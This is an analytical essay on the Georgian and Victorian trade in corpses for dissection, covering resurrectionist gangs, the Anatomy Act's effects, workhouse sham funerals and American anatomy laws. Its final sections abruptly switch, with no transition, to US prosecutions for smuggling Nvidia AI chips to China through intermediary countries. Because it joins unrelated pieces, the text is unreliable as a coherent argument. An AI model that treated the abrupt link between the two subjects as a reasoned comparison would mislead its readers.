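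A rough comparison suggests that both mattered. Naples's gang alone sold 349 bodies in England in 1809–10, and the whole of London used 450 to 500 in 1828. There were other sellers in 1810, so the total can't have grown much, yet the price had at least doubled. If demand had grown while the cost of each theft stayed the same, the trade should have expanded at the old price. Instead, each extra body seems to have become harder to get. Families were hiring watchmen and buying iron coffins, and London's resurrectionists were going as far as Yarmouth, over a hundred miles away. With costs rising like this, each lawful body would probably have displaced somewhat less than one stolen body.

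Teachers also sold bodies to their students at a loss, because they feared that dissection in London would otherwise stop, and made up the difference from lecture fees. Students therefore had less reason to buy fewer bodies when prices rose, which made it easier for the teachers' suppliers to keep raising them.

Peel warned Warburton that a badly designed remedy might raise the price of bodies further. According to an article in Dickens Journals Online, the price later fell, and students paid four pounds for a body instead of ten.

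### Sextons, gangs and the teaching season

A resurrectionist needed to know who had just died and where the body lay. Sextons, gravediggers and undertakers sold that information, and many cemetery keepers took bribes to ignore the thefts. Those who lost their jobs for it tended to join the gangs. Naples started this way, at the Spa Fields burial ground.

The gangs preferred the graves of the poor. "A. B.", probably the gang leader Ben Crouch, told the committee that he might get three or four bodies from a workhouse burial in one night's digging, and that he had taken hardly half a dozen wealthier people in his career. His record was 23 bodies in four nights. At a single grave, the men dug down to the head of the coffin, broke it open and pulled the body out with a rope. One of them claimed to have done this in a quarter of an hour, though the grave was shallow and the earth loose.

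Thieves also stole bodies before burial. They broke into houses where a body was kept before the funeral, and a police officer called Glennon said he had recovered between 50 and 100 bodies taken this way. Couples in mourning dress went to workhouses to claim dead strangers as relatives. Some cheap undertakers sold the corpse and let the family bury a weighted coffin.

Demand followed the academic calendar. The schools taught from October to May, and Naples's diary has no entries for May, June or July. The moon also limited when the gang could work, and on 25 February 1812 Naples noted that they could not go out because it was full. After a successful night the men usually left the bodies at one of the schools, went round the others for orders, and sent some to Edinburgh. The work paid well. The nine share-outs for which the diary gives an amount, between 14 December 1811 and 4 April 1812,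 total about £117 a man. Even two decades later, an East End silk weaver might make only five shillings a week.

Bodies travelled long distances. In October 1826 sailors at Liverpool noticed a stench from three casks labelled "Bitter Salts" that were waiting to be shipped to Leith, the port of Edinburgh. The police found 11 salted corpses in the casks and another 22 in the cellar the casks had come from, underneath a schoolroom. Sellers in Dublin also sent bodies to Edinburgh, because buyers there paid more.

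Two police officers told the committee that about ten men in London made their living from the trade, while nearly 200 others took part occasionally. The regulars tried to keep the market to themselves. If a school bought elsewhere, they might break in and slash the bodies until they were useless, or tell the police where the bodies were. Joshua Brookes, who owned an anatomy school, once refused to pay a gang its five-guinea opening fee. The men dumped two decomposing corpses in the streets near his school, and a mob gathered after two young women stumbled over one of them. *The gruesome true story of the bodysnatchers who robbed graves*, in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, quotes Brookes calling resurrectionists "the most iniquitous set of villains that ever lived".

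In 1816 Crouch's men, whom historians call the Borough Gang, stopped supplying St Thomas's Hospital and demanded two guineas more for each body. The school turned to freelancers. Members of the gang then burst into the dissecting room, threatened the students and attacked the corpses. The school called the police, but feared publicity so much that it paid its attackers' bail and opened negotiations.

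The anatomists also tried to organise, forming an Anatomical Club whose members promised not to pay above an agreed price. John Flint South, a surgeon who knew the trade, thought they did not keep the promise very faithfully. A teacher without bodies lost his students to a rival who had them, so every member was tempted to pay a little extra. New schools also kept opening and bidding against the old ones. Unlike the sellers, the anatomists apparently had no way to punish anyone who broke ranks.

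The law gave little protection against body snatching. It did not count as theft, and the Court of King's Bench did not confirm that it was even a misdemeanour until 1788, when it fined a defendant five marks, a little over £3. In 1814 officers in Holborn caught three known resurrectionists with seven bodies in a cart, but the magistrates soon discharged them. A London magistrate told the committee that he had seen no more than six cases in six years. The reformer Thomas Southwood Smith counted 14 convictions in England in 1823.

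Those who did go to prison usually served about six months, and their customers often paid them some compensation. In 1829 Cooper paid a resurrectionist called Vaughan ten shillings for each of the 26 weeks he had spent in gaol, twice the silk weaver's wage. Armed relatives were probably a greater danger than the courts. In 1830 grave robbers and watchmen exchanged about 60 shots in a churchyard at Glasnevin, near Dublin.

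### Students who left, and people who were murdered

Some students avoided the London market by studying elsewhere. Warburton told the Commons that about 200 English students were in Paris and 300 in Dublin, with others in Dutch, Flemish and German schools. More might have gone if the College of Surgeons had not required its candidates to learn surgery in the United Kingdom.

Bodies were cheap in Paris because French law gave the city's two dissecting schools those that nobody claimed from the hospitals within 24 hours. A student at either school paid between 3 and 12 francs for a body, or roughly two to ten shillings, while one in London cost at least eight guineas (168 shillings).

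Dublin had no such system. Its burial grounds were badly guarded, so students who went to Dublin were moving to a cheaper black market. *Anatomy Bill. Mr. Guthrie's Lectures* (1830) reported the surgeon G. J. Guthrie's claim that people in Dublin had no fear of dissection and that anatomists got bodies "almost for nothing". The gunfight at Glasnevin a few weeks earlier makes it hard to believe that people there had no such fear. Bailey adds that exports to Edinburgh often left the Irish schools short of bodies.

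National Geographic puts the loss of students from London in 1828 at 20%. The committee's figures show a fall of that size between 1823 and 1828. However, the 1823 figure was Brookes's estimate and the 1828 figure came from the schools, so part of the fall may be a difference in counting. The committee said only that the fall was "probably" due to students going abroad.

Other students did without bodies. The Apothecaries' Company, which licensed most ordinary practitioners, stopped insisting on dissection and issued more than 400 certificates a year. Edinburgh's medical students complained in a petition that scarcity and an "exorbitant price" were holding back their studies, according to the auctioneers Lyon & Turnbull (2014), who described the petition for a sale.

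The most notorious response was murder. *Curious afterlives* recounts that in 1828 Burke and Hare killed at least 16 people in Edinburgh, mostly poor travellers whom few would miss, and sold the bodies to the anatomist Robert Knox. The police caught them after the body of Mary Docherty, an Irish beggar, was found in a tea chest at Knox's school. According to the University of Otago's *Report from the Select Committee on Anatomy*, the committee had reported some months earlier, so the case for reform did not originally depend on the murders.

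In November 1831 John Bishop, Thomas Williams and another man brought a boy's body to King's College in London. They had already tried to sell it to four other buyers. The porter was suspicious, and the anatomist Richard Partridge pretended he needed to change a £50 note to keep the men waiting while someone fetched the police. Bishop and Williams later confessed to killing the boy and two other people, and both were hanged.

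Medical writers blamed the law. *A Letter to the Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1829), a review of a pamphlet by Guthrie, described the Edinburgh killers as miscreants "called into action by the present laws". This argument has some merit. Nine guineas was about nine months' pay for a silk weaver, and thieves took bodies before burial so often that a fresh corpse with no sign of a grave did not by itself alarm a dissecting-room porter.

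Scarcity made murder profitable, but it's a poor predictor of how many people will commit it. Anatomists had been paying high prices for hundreds of bodies a year for years, and only these two groups of killers are well documented. There may have been others, but newspapers are no guide to the number, because they reported ordinary assaults as attempted "burkings". Bailey also found no trace in the Edinburgh court records of a man who had supposedly poisoned his victims with arsenic in their snuff.

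### Did the legal limit cause the trade?

Londoners were already stealing bodies before the Murder Act of 1752, so the Act cannot have started the trade. The earliest known prosecution in the city was in 1717, when Joseph Bowen was accused of taking a body from the New Churchyard and trying to sell it, according to MOLA's *Archaeological research for Crossrail reveals the murky past of the New Churchyard*. Surgeons who taught private anatomy courses were behind most of the early cases and bribed gravediggers to steal the bodies.

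Anatomists were already short of lawful bodies before 1752. A statute of Henry VIII's reign gave the Company of Barbers and Surgeons four executed criminals a year, which was enough as long as the Company kept dissection to itself. In 1714 it reprimanded the surgeon William Cheselden for dissecting at home, which had drawn its members away from the public lectures. Private courses still multiplied, and students began to expect to dissect for themselves instead of watching a professor do it. The legal limit had caused little difficulty in 1600 but was far too low by 1800, although the law had changed little. If Devereaux is right that the Murder Act reduced dissections of criminals in London, grave robbing should have increased soon after 1752, but nobody has the counts to test this.

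Growing demand is therefore part of the explanation, as *Human dissection and comparative anatomy* (2026) also argues, but it is not enough on its own, because anatomy was flourishing on the Continent as well. The committee heard that body snatching was unknown in France, Austria, Portugal, Holland and the German and Italian states, which all let anatomists have the bodies of some of the poor who died in hospitals or at public expense. In the United States, where most schools had no regular lawful supply, anatomists in Philadelphia and Baltimore took bodies from paupers' graves by an understanding with the authorities.

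These reports came largely from witnesses who wanted Britain to copy France, and "unknown" may only mean that nobody had complained. The countries also differed in their attitudes to the dead. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain without the legal supply. Harsher punishment does not explain it, since a French grave robber faced three months to a year in prison, much the same as an English one. The evidence suggests that the limit on legal supply made a black market likely once enough people wanted to dissect, while the number of students and the difficulty of stealing determined its size and prices.

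The committee concluded that a plentiful lawful supply would end body snatching, but its figures showed a smaller margin than it implied. In 127 London parishes, 3,744 people died in workhouses in 1827, and no relative attended the funerals of about 1,108 of them. The committee expected workhouses to yield "many times" the number of bodies then coming from graves, but 1,108 is little more than twice that number, and almost exactly what 500 students needed. If the 200 students in Paris came home, the need would rise to about 1,575. Other parishes had not yet sent in their returns, and hospitals would provide more bodies. But a family that had stayed away from a pauper's funeral might well turn up to prevent a dissection.

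## Inspectors' records and local archives: the trade in bodies after 1832

In August 1832 the Anatomy Act opened up the lawful supply of bodies that the Select Committee had recommended. This allows a before-and-after test, though an imperfect one, because nobody counted stolen bodies in either period. A grave robbery left a record only if somebody caught the robbers or noticed the empty coffin. The Act's inspectors counted lawfully supplied bodies every quarter, and many of their letters and reports survive in the National Archives at Kew.

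### How quickly grave robbing declined

The London trade seems to have collapsed within a few years of the Act. The historian M. J. Durey, whose study of the capital's anatomy schools covers 1820 to 1842, found only isolated cases of grave robbing there after the Act, but it remained a problem in the provinces throughout the 1830s (cited in *Procuring Corpses*, MacDonald's 2009 history of the anatomy inspectors). By 1844 little of the old trade was left. *Modern Sociology*, an 1896 article in a hospital newspaper, supposed that few people remembered the resurrectionists "except as a tradition".

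The provinces probably lagged because the Act allowed workhouses to release bodies but did not oblige them to. A London school could approach dozens of parishes, but a provincial school depended on a few local institutions, and if they refused, it was no better off than before the Act. Cambridge's anatomists did not persuade the local Poor Law union, which ran the workhouse, to supply them until 1855, according to Hurren's *A Pauper Dead-House* (2004). Until then they got some bodies from the hulks, old ships on the Thames used as prisons. MacDonald notes that anatomists favoured the hulks because the men who died there were fairly young.

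Bodies also became cheaper. Dickens Journals Online's *Use and Abuse of the Dead* reproduces an 1858 article from Household Words, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited. According to the article, a student now paid four pounds for a body instead of ten.

The article gives no source for the four pounds, but payments by Guy's Hospital in the same decade suggest what the money covered. Guy's paid an undertaker £3 10s to bury each pauper its students had dissected and a workhouse master a little under ten shillings for each certificate, a total of just under four pounds. If other hospitals had similar costs, students were paying for the burial and the certificate, and nothing for the body.

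Under the theory of a capped supply, the price can drop well below the resurrectionists' costs only when lawful bodies meet nearly all the demand. The fall from ten pounds to four therefore suggests that the lawful supply had caught up by the 1850s, although the committee's figures had pointed to only a thin margin. The comparison is rough, because teachers before 1832 often sold bodies to students at a loss and the ten pounds may be what the teachers paid. Four pounds was also about what Joseph Naples's gang had charged in 1810. That price could undercut the resurrectionists of 1832 partly because each theft had become more expensive since 1810.

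### Other causes of the decline

According to the Household Words article in Dickens Journals Online, the public and many doctors turned against the resurrectionists' trade after the London murders of 1831, and surgeons found it harder than ever to study. An attempt to import bodies from France failed when smugglers hid rolls of lace in the corpses' mouths. Some of the trade's decline may therefore have happened in the months before the Act passed in August 1832. But public hostility had never stopped the schools from buying for long, and without a new source of bodies they would probably have gone back to the resurrectionists.

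Another possible reason for the decline in grave robbing is the disappearance of London's private anatomy schools. MacDonald notes that by the 1840s they had closed or merged with larger ones. With fewer schools bidding against each other, a teacher had less reason to pay a gang's price. The timing fits poorly, though, because grave robbing in London seems to have dwindled while some of these schools were still open. The Act may also have helped to close the schools, because they had no wards, while hospitals had lawful possession of the bodies of patients who died in their care with no family at hand.

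Better preservation came too late to explain why the resurrectionists disappeared in the 1830s. William Hunter had little use for a body more than a week old. Sheffield General Cemetery's *Pauper Funerals* lists 56 burials from the town's medical school between 1869 and 1880, each four to six weeks after the death. In 1901 Cambridge's anatomists spent about four months preserving one man's body and buried him eleven months after he died. A school that could store bodies did not need fresh ones every week of the winter, so embalming may well have helped to keep the resurrectionists from coming back.

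The certificates are harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in body snatching, because the same Act introduced both them and the lawful supply. From 1832 an anatomist who accepted a body without a medical certificate risked three months in prison, and bodies stolen from graves had none. Household Words credited the regulations with ending the old forms of body snatching. British evidence alone cannot show how much of the decline came from cheap lawful bodies and how much from buyers' fear of uncertified ones.

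### The funerals at Newington workhouse

The certificates gave less protection against the people who filled them in. Mary Whitehead died in the workhouse of St Mary Newington, in south London, on 30 January 1857. Her daughter Louisa Mixer asked the workhouse master, Alfred Feist, whether more than one person could follow the coffin, and he said they could for eighteen pence each.

On the Monday, Mixer came with her sister and asked to see their mother's body. Feist lifted the lid of a coffin in the dead-house, told the women not to go too near, and sent them to a waiting room. Half an hour later they got into a coach, followed the hearse to Mile End and watched the burial. Their mother's body went to Guy's Hospital the same day. Jack the Ripper Tour's *Selling The Dead Paupers* transcribes the 1858 newspaper reports that give this account.

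Robert Hogg, the parish undertaker, explained the method in court. After the students at Guy's had finished with a body, he brought the remains back to the workhouse instead of taking them straight to a cemetery. When another inmate died and relatives came for the funeral, the hearse carried the earlier remains under that inmate's name, and the inmate's body went to Guy's. Hogg said this had happened ten or fifteen times in the past year, on Feist's orders. Feist had often assured him that the mourners were not relatives and had only come for the ride. Hogg could not say what was in the coffin that Whitehead's daughters followed.

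Each substitution earned him two fees. According to Dickens Journals Online, Guy's paid him £3 10s to bury the dissected remains, and the parish paid him 5s 6d to bury the woman whose body was being sent for dissection. He told the court he had not known he had no right to both.

The accountant at Guy's testified to paying Feist £19 10s in 1856 and £26 in 1857 (Household Words reported the second sum as £27) as a gratuity for preparing certificates and returns. The accountant had paid earlier masters in the same way since 1849. At a little under ten shillings a certificate, the payments imply about 40 bodies in 1856 and more than 50 in 1857, although the accountant refused to say that each certificate represented a body. On those figures, sham funerals accounted for perhaps a quarter of the bodies that Newington sent to Guy's. The rest may well have been unclaimed paupers, as the Act intended.

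At the Old Bailey in February 1858, the prosecutor conceded that Feist had complied with every formality the Act required, but the jury still convicted him. The jury found that he and Hogg had delayed the burials so that Feist could profit, and that the relatives would have asked for burial without dissection if the sham funerals had not deceived them.

In April the appeal judges quashed the conviction, ruling that the law allowed what he had done. Their decision fits the wording of the Act, which let a workhouse master release a body unless the dead person or a relative had objected. Relatives who believed they were at the funeral had no reason to object.

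### What the law allowed

Three years earlier, a surgeon named Parrott had obtained the body of a man who died in a workhouse by pretending to act for the nearest relatives. He wanted to examine the man, a friend who he said had asked him to do it. *A common law power to dissect* recounts that the Surrey Quarter Sessions convicted Parrott for not notifying the inspector. He may have been carrying out his friend's wishes, while Feist, who had sent in his certificates, deceived grieving families for money.

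Hospitals had more freedom. In Glasgow in 1877, a prosecutor dropped a case against two doctors who had dissected bodies without notifying the inspector, after an advocate argued that the Act did not cover post-mortem examinations. If a hospital doctor could call a dissection a post-mortem, it would not appear in the inspectors' returns.

According to Jack the Ripper Tour, the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1844 made it illegal for individuals to profit from selling paupers' bodies to anatomy schools. The payments to Newington's masters that came out in court began five years later.

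The practice continued into the twentieth century. Frank Hyde, a pauper aged 50, died in Yarmouth workhouse on 11 April 1901. The workhouse register recorded that friends had buried him, but a local newspaper found no sign of him in the cemetery and alleged that the master's clerk had made 15 shillings by sending him to Cambridge. The workhouse's visiting committee investigated and found that 26 bodies had gone to the Cambridge anatomy school since 1880. Each time, Hurren writes, the clerk had staged a funeral with a coffin filled with sand, sawdust or the like. Hyde's body travelled to Cambridge by train in a "death-box", and the anatomy school eventually buried him there in an unmarked grave with five other people.

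At 15 shillings each, all 26 bodies would have brought in £19 10s, the same amount Feist received from Guy's in 1856 alone. Yarmouth was a small supplier, sending little more than one body a year. It had also supplied Cambridge earlier, as Hurren mentions several cases of grave robbing for the university's anatomists that came to light in Yarmouth in 1809.

These cases mix lawful and unlawful acts, sometimes within one funeral. The entries marked "probably" in the table are inferences from the statutes, because no court ruled on them.

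| Dealing | Legal position |
|---|---|
| A workhouse master quietly releases a body that no relative has asked to bury | Lawful |
| Feist sends a body to Guy's after a mock funeral | Lawful, according to the appeal judges in 1858 |
| Feist accepts yearly gratuities from Guy's | Probably unlawful under the 1844 Act |
| Hogg charges the parish for burials that did not happen | Probably fraud, but he escaped prosecution by giving evidence |
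| Parrott dissects a workhouse inmate without notifying the inspector | Unlawful |
| Yarmouth workhouse sends bodies to Cambridge | Probably lawful if the master consented and no relative had required burial |
| The clerk at Yarmouth takes a fee | Probably unlawful under the 1844 Act |

Most of the bodies in these cases therefore reached the dissecting room lawfully, or at least in a way that no court would punish. The crimes mainly involved money and false records. The resurrectionists, by contrast, broke the law every time they opened a grave.

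### The inspectors

The inspectors kept the fullest records of the trade in bodies and should be the best witnesses to it. The anatomy inspectorate was the first of 23 that British governments set up between 1832 and 1876, ahead of those for factories, prisons and mines. From December 1836 its only inspector for England and Scotland was J. C. Somerville, who had promised anatomy teachers to keep their returns secret. The Home Office, which oversaw him, had more and more new laws to administer and was increasingly overworked.

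Before he became an inspector, Somerville had assisted at a London anatomy school and testified to the Select Committee. He was a protégé of Henry Warburton, who wrote the Act. After the government dismissed Somerville in 1842, two former army surgeons, Rutherford Alcock and John Bacot, took over. Alcock left within two years to become British consul in a Chinese port. In November 1842 he had written to the guardians who managed the Newington workhouse, so the inspectorate had been dealing with that workhouse for at least 14 years when Mary Whitehead died.

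The inspectors had to police the supply of bodies and also keep it flowing, but they could not order a workhouse to give bodies up. Some boards encouraged doubtful relatives to claim bodies, while others favoured one hospital over the rest. According to Household Words, sharing the bodies fairly took all the inspector's tact, because he had no legal power to impose it. An inspector who exposed a helpful workhouse master might lose the bodies that master sent.

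*Procuring Corpses* argues that between 1842 and 1858 the inspectors often became involved in unlawful and unethical ways of obtaining and distributing bodies. Australian Book Review's review of MacDonald's later book, *Possessing the Dead*, describes anatomists, inspectors and museum curators breaking the law and concealing it. The inspectors were few and had little power to compel anyone, so their conduct looks at least as much like weakness as corruption.

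The inspectors' returns do not reveal frauds like the one at Newington. Hogg took Feist's certificates to the inspector and obtained authority to move Whitehead's body, and a teacher at Guy's recorded its arrival. The official count therefore included her as an ordinary unclaimed pauper. A rise in certified bodies shows that anatomists were buying through the lawful channel, but not that all of the bodies were really unclaimed. Ivory trade records have the same limitation when poached ivory carries valid papers.

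Judging by the hospital press, inspection had not improved much by the twentieth century. *Hospital Mortuaries and Dead-Houses* (1905) reported abuses "opposed to public decency" in the dead-houses of some London medical schools, and blamed a lack of efficient official inspection. The article withheld the details, so it is hard to tell how serious the abuses were.

### How historians judge the Act

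Judged by Durey's evidence on grave robbing, the Act succeeded quickly in London and slowly elsewhere. Ruth Richardson, whose *Death, Dissection and the Destitute* (1988) is the starting point for most later work, judges the Act by whose bodies it took. She writes that "a feared and hated punishment for murder became one for poverty" (quoted in Ward, *The Criminal Corpse, Anatomists and the Criminal Law*). Ward adds that the destitute dreaded dissection well into the twentieth century.

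Richardson also doubts that Parliament left sales out of the Act by accident, because Thomas Wakley had campaigned for years in his medical journal, the Lancet, for a ban on buying and selling the dead. MacDonald agrees that the bill's supporters wanted cheaper corpses and did not want to stop the selling. According to Richardson, the public knew while Somerville was in office that unclaimed bodies went for dissection, but not how they got there.

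Hurren's *Dying for Victorian Medicine* estimates that 125,000 people were dissected in England between about 1834 and 1929. That is an average of about 1,300 a year, nearly three times the number London's schools used in 1828. The total could be far off, because many medical schools' registers have disappeared and workhouse records of the bodies are incomplete. For Cambridge, Hurren reconstructed the numbers from a churchyard's burial registers, left out any burial where no official from the anatomy school was present, and concluded that the result was probably too low.

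Durey and Hurren can both be right, since grave robbing could shrink while dissection grew. They disagree about what the Act achieved. Hurren describes a business in the dead poor, involving dealers, undertakers and railway deliveries, that outlived the resurrectionists by a century, and reviewers have treated this as a correction to the idea that Richardson had settled the subject. But most of that business was lawful, so it is misleading to treat all 125,000 bodies as a continuing black market. At the Newington workhouse, the illicit trade involved a minority of the bodies. If that was typical, the illicit trade was much smaller than the one that had once supplied almost every body for dissection in London, but nobody knows whether it was typical. Feist's scheme was discovered, but a workhouse that hid a similar one would have left no trace.

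### The American states as a check

Britain passed a single Act in 1832, so other changes in the 1830s might explain what followed. American states legalised the dissection of unclaimed bodies at different times. If lawful supply ended grave robbing, the practice should have ended in each state soon after its law passed.

New York's 1854 anatomy law did not end grave robbing. On the night of 5 October 1874, somebody robbed a grave at Lime Stone Hill, near Buffalo. A widower named Carey took a body away from the local medical college, believing it to be his wife's. *The Recent Grave Robbery in This City*, an editorial in a medical journal, insisted that he was wrong. Three doctors said that Mrs Carey had died of extensive cancer, and the body from the college had none. The editorial also argued that the college would never have run such a risk. It may have been right about the body, but the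 grave was still empty, and many people in the city continued to blame the college.

Quebec had several anatomy laws before 1883 and still had body snatchers. That year it replaced them with an act that *The New Anatomy Act* called a new departure in preventing the crime. Lawmakers had evidently decided that permitting institutions to hand over bodies was not enough, so the act required every institution that received government money to give its unclaimed dead to the medical schools through inspectors. Only a first cousin or closer relative could prevent this, by claiming the body within 24 hours.

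Pennsylvania made a similar change in the same year. Its new board of anatomy teachers received all the bodies that would otherwise have been buried at public expense, and divided them among the schools in proportion to their student numbers. *Pennsylvania Anatomical Act*, published in 1885, praised the law's "excellent working", but it was written for doctors in Illinois and elsewhere who wanted laws of their own, so it was likely to be enthusiastic. The scheme resembled one that *Household Words* had proposed in 1858, in which all the bodies would go to a single building and the inspector would share them out. Michigan's legislature also kept adjusting its rules, and had amended an 1875 law by 1881, according to *Anatomical Material*.

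The date of a state's first anatomy act is therefore a poor guide to when its schools had enough lawful bodies. An act that merely allows institutions to release bodies may produce few, and a small increase leaves most of a black market in place. This fits the slow decline in the English provinces, where the schools had the same Act as London but fewer workhouses to ask for bodies. It also suggests that the certificates and penalties were not enough by themselves. The American evidence supports the case for lawful supply only weakly, because these accounts come from medical journals and contain no counts of robbed graves before and after each law.

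### Who bore the cost

Anatomists and students gained cheap bodies and protection from prosecution, and ratepayers saved money. Newington's parish paid Hogg 5s 6d for a pauper's funeral, far less than it cost, and Household Words accused the authorities of setting the fee low knowing that he would make up the difference elsewhere. The hospital's money, and therefore the dissections, subsidised the burial of the parish poor.

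The burden fell on people who died in institutions and on their families. A British medical journal's review of an American proposal, the *Report of the Select Committee of the House of Representatives*, defended taking only unclaimed paupers. It argued that this spared the feelings of friends, so that only the dying could suffer, and that the thought of dissection would usually matter little to "the lowest classes".

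Evidence from the workhouses shows that "unclaimed" bodies often had families. The poor feared dissection even more than a pauper's burial, according to Sheffield General Cemetery. Louisa Mixer visited her mother on the day her mother died and came back with her sister for the funeral. Two sisters of another inmate, Phoebe Clark, followed a stranger's remains to Victoria Park. "Unclaimed" often meant only that a family had no money, as Hurren writes of Frank Hyde's friends and relatives. It could also mean that nobody had told them, since workhouse masters had no duty to inform the next of kin of a death, as Thackray Museum's *Dissection, the Anatomy Act, and the Workhouse* explains.

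The resurrectionists had also taken mostly paupers, and the Act continued to draw on the same people, in larger numbers and with official approval. But it changed how a poor family could protect its dead. Before 1832, relatives could watch a grave every night until the body had decayed too far to be worth stealing, as *Modern Sociology* describes. Afterwards, they had to object formally to a workhouse master, who might earn ten shillings each time a family didn't object.

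## Indictments and investigations: how controlled chips reach China

The most detailed evidence about how smuggled chips reach China comes from criminal cases, because no inspector counts the chips every quarter. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, reviewed five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. American prosecutors have announced at least six such cases, and prosecutors in Taiwan have charged another nine people.

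Most of this evidence consists of accusations. A grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side, and a criminal complaint requires even less. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, although defendants who plead guilty usually hope for a shorter sentence and may have promised to testify against others. Two men have pleaded guilty so far in the largest American cases, Alan Hao Hsu in Houston and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun in New York. EconoTimes also mentions judgments among its five cases and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

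### The usual route

Prosecutors describe much the same route in most of the cases. An American company sells chips or servers to a buyer whose paperwork appears to be in order. The buyer hides the real customer by claiming that the equipment is for its own use or for a permitted customer. The equipment goes to a country for which the exporter needs no licence, and someone there sends it on to China.

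Kovar (2026) describes one such order in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade, a computer supplier near Los Angeles, allegedly bought 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. Someone who prosecutors say was part of the scheme later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

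Much of this smuggling can look legal while it is happening. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Los Angeles said that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need licences at the time, so the papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States. The exporters had allegedly lined up a Chinese customer and knowingly named someone else as the end user.

The transit country varies. Malaysia appears in at least two of the American cases and Thailand in two, while the Taiwanese case involves Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for five countries (Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil), with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. The first four appear in these prosecutions. Japan is not among the five, although eight servers allegedly passed through it.

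### Companies that stand in for the real buyer

Some of the stand-in companies were flimsy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced that prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, had charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Their alleged front was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a deal. Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) reported that the men sent hundreds of chips to China through Malaysia.

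The Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, involved more money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help pay for the scheme. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

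Two other men face charges, still unproven, connected with the Houston scheme. One is Tom Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. Prosecutors say his associates bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be supplying customers in the United States, or in countries to which the chips could be exported without a licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

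Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company. He allegedly found people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and discussed what false story might persuade the authorities to release detained equipment.

The Houston network could apparently get its chips without raising the question of an export licence, because a supplier who thinks the customer is American has no export to check. The network then had to pass the goods off as something else at the border. In the Lui case, by contrast, the shipments openly left for Malaysia and Singapore, and the alleged lie was about who would use the chips.

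Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled at more than $300 million, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* adds that they contained Nvidia components. The sales took place in 2023 and 2024. Kovar reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have no obvious use for AI servers on that scale.

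In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. That claim deserves caution because Kovar's summary of the indictment mentions only a buyer based in China.

Two other American cases are similar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China from the Los Angeles area. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reported that in March 2026 prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring from mid-2023 to buy servers from a Californian company and send them to China through a firm in Thailand.

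### The Super Micro case

The largest case involved orders for billions of dollars' worth of servers, which a property company with no property deals could not easily have placed. The buyer in this case was more convincing, and prosecutors say it had help from inside the company selling the servers.

The indictment, which a Manhattan court unsealed in March 2026, names three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the California server maker Super Micro Computer in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

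The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers as if for itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

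Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for diversion outside those weeks. The full amount diverted could be anywhere between the two figures, although news reports often treat the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

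The court record also includes an August 2025 audit in which, according to EconoTimes, Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the staff were looking at dummies, because the real machines were already in China. At about $280,000 each, the average price Lui allegedly paid, 2,107 servers would cost about $590 million. Newer models cost more, so the real value may have been well above that, but the audit count alone does not come close to accounting for $2.5 billion.

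Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of showing dummy servers to the Commerce Department in December 2025. On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. (EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but AsiaOne reported the plea a month earlier.) Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

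Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

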